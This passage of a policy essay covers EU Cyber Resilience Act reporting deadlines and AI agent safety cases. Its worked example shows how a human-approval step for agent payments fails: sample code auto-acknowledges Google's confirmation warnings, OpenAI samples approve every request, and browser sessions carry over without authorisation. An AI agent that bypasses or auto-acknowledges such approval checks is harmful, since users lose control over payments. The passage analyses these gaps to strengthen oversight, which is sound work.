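|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | Within a month |

Open-source stewards, such as foundations that support a project's development, will also have to report. Their duty will extend only as far as their involvement in development, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that this duty doesn't apply yet.

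The Act's wider rules on secure design and vulnerability handling start later. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says products must comply fully by December 2027, and Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* gives the day as 11 December. Some products that are particularly important for cybersecurity may then need an independent assessment before sale, so the law could also introduce a form of certification.

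The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the reporting duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems. The reporting deadline is counted from when the manufacturer learns that a vulnerability is being exploited. A company that keeps few logs will learn of fewer attacks, so the reporting duty alone does little to encourage monitoring.

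The Act also concerns the security of products. It probably wouldn't require a report when a model sends money to the wrong supplier by mistake, and it doesn't cover how a customer deploys an agent. The Code of Practice could cover some harms that involve no attacker. For example, a provider has 15 days to report serious harm to property after learning that its model was involved. But the provider may never learn this unless a downstream developer or user tells it.

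Many companies may not know their duties. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations, OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research, in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. Greenbone sells vulnerability-management products, so it benefits when readers worry about the deadline, but it didn't run the survey.

Laws can also improve what developers receive from providers. Poor documentation tied with lack of staff as the highest-rated challenge in Gao and colleagues' survey. Under the Code's transparency chapter, signatories document their models and share the documentation with downstream users on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This helps developers who request the documentation and have time to read it.

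Of the four responses, safer defaults probably protect the most deployments for the least effort, because a maintainer makes the change once. But deployers can change the defaults, so they don't give a provider the evidence for a safety case. Audits of real deployments can supply that evidence, but it would make sense to reserve them for uses where a failure would be serious.

### An example: approval before payments

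Suppose a provider's safety case says that its agent can't make a harmful payment because a user approves every payment first. Google's Computer Use tool shows what has to happen for this to be true. Its built-in policy on financial transactions blocks such actions or requires confirmation. A payment might go like this:

1. A user asks the agent to pay a supplier's £480 invoice.
2. The model fills in the bank's payment form and proposes to click "Send".
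3. Google's safety system marks the click as needing confirmation.
4. The application shows the request to the user and waits for an answer.
5. If the user agrees, the application clicks the button and tells Google that someone has acknowledged the warning.

Google controls the third step, but the developer controls the fourth. In Google's sample code, the function that should ask the user prints the warning and then continues without waiting for a reply. The function is plainly a placeholder, because a comment shows the alternative of stopping and the guide tells developers to prompt the user. But if a developer copied it unchanged, the application would acknowledge every warning without asking anyone. OpenAI's sample code for cancelling a customer's order also approves every pending request automatically.

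Google would receive the same acknowledgement whether or not a person had agreed. A provider's records could therefore show that applications acknowledged 100% of payment warnings, even if no user had seen one. The provider would have reason to investigate an application that never refuses or always answers within a fraction of a second.

Approval can also fail because the safety system doesn't recognise a click as a payment. The application might also have a direct connection to a payment service, which a check on screen actions wouldn't cover. Dai and colleagues identified 60 open-source projects in which a browser session, such as a signed-in page, could carry over and influence a later action. Seven had no approval or authorisation control. Even when the application requests approval, a user may see the right supplier's name but miss a wrong account number.

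These failures combine. If 90% of wrong payments go through applications that ask a person for approval, and people notice 80% of the wrong payments they see, approval stops 72% of all wrong payments. These figures are invented, but they show why counting applications with an approval screen isn't enough. A provider could claim that approval stops 95% of wrong payments only if both figures were at least 95% and at least one was higher.

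The following evidence from deployments would justify the assumption:

- The share of agents' payments that go through applications that ask a person. Counting payments matters because one large application may handle more of them than a hundred small ones.
- Records that match each payment to a person's earlier approval of the same payee and amount.
- Tests of every route to a payment, including scheduled tasks and direct connections, repeated after major updates.
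- Trials in which testers plant a wrong payee or amount and count how many users notice during ordinary work.
- Reports of wrong payments from customers and banks, together with the total number of payments, so that the provider can calculate a rate.

Testers could check a random sample instead of every application. If they chose 60 at random and all 60 asked users before paying, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of applications fail to ask. The sample would have to be random because developers who volunteer for a test are probably more careful than the rest. The test also wouldn't measure whether users read the requests.

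Some of this evidence would be expensive or intrusive. Payment records reveal a company's suppliers and finances, so many customers wouldn't want to share them with a model provider. An independent auditor could check the records and pass on only the totals.

A provider that can't get the evidence could check whether its safety case holds without approval. It could also rely on controls outside the application. A bank that confirms the payee and amount in its own app will ask the customer regardless of what the agent's developer has done, though customers can approve those requests out of habit too. A payment card with a £500 limit would still allow the £480 invoice, but it would cap the loss even if nobody was paying attention.
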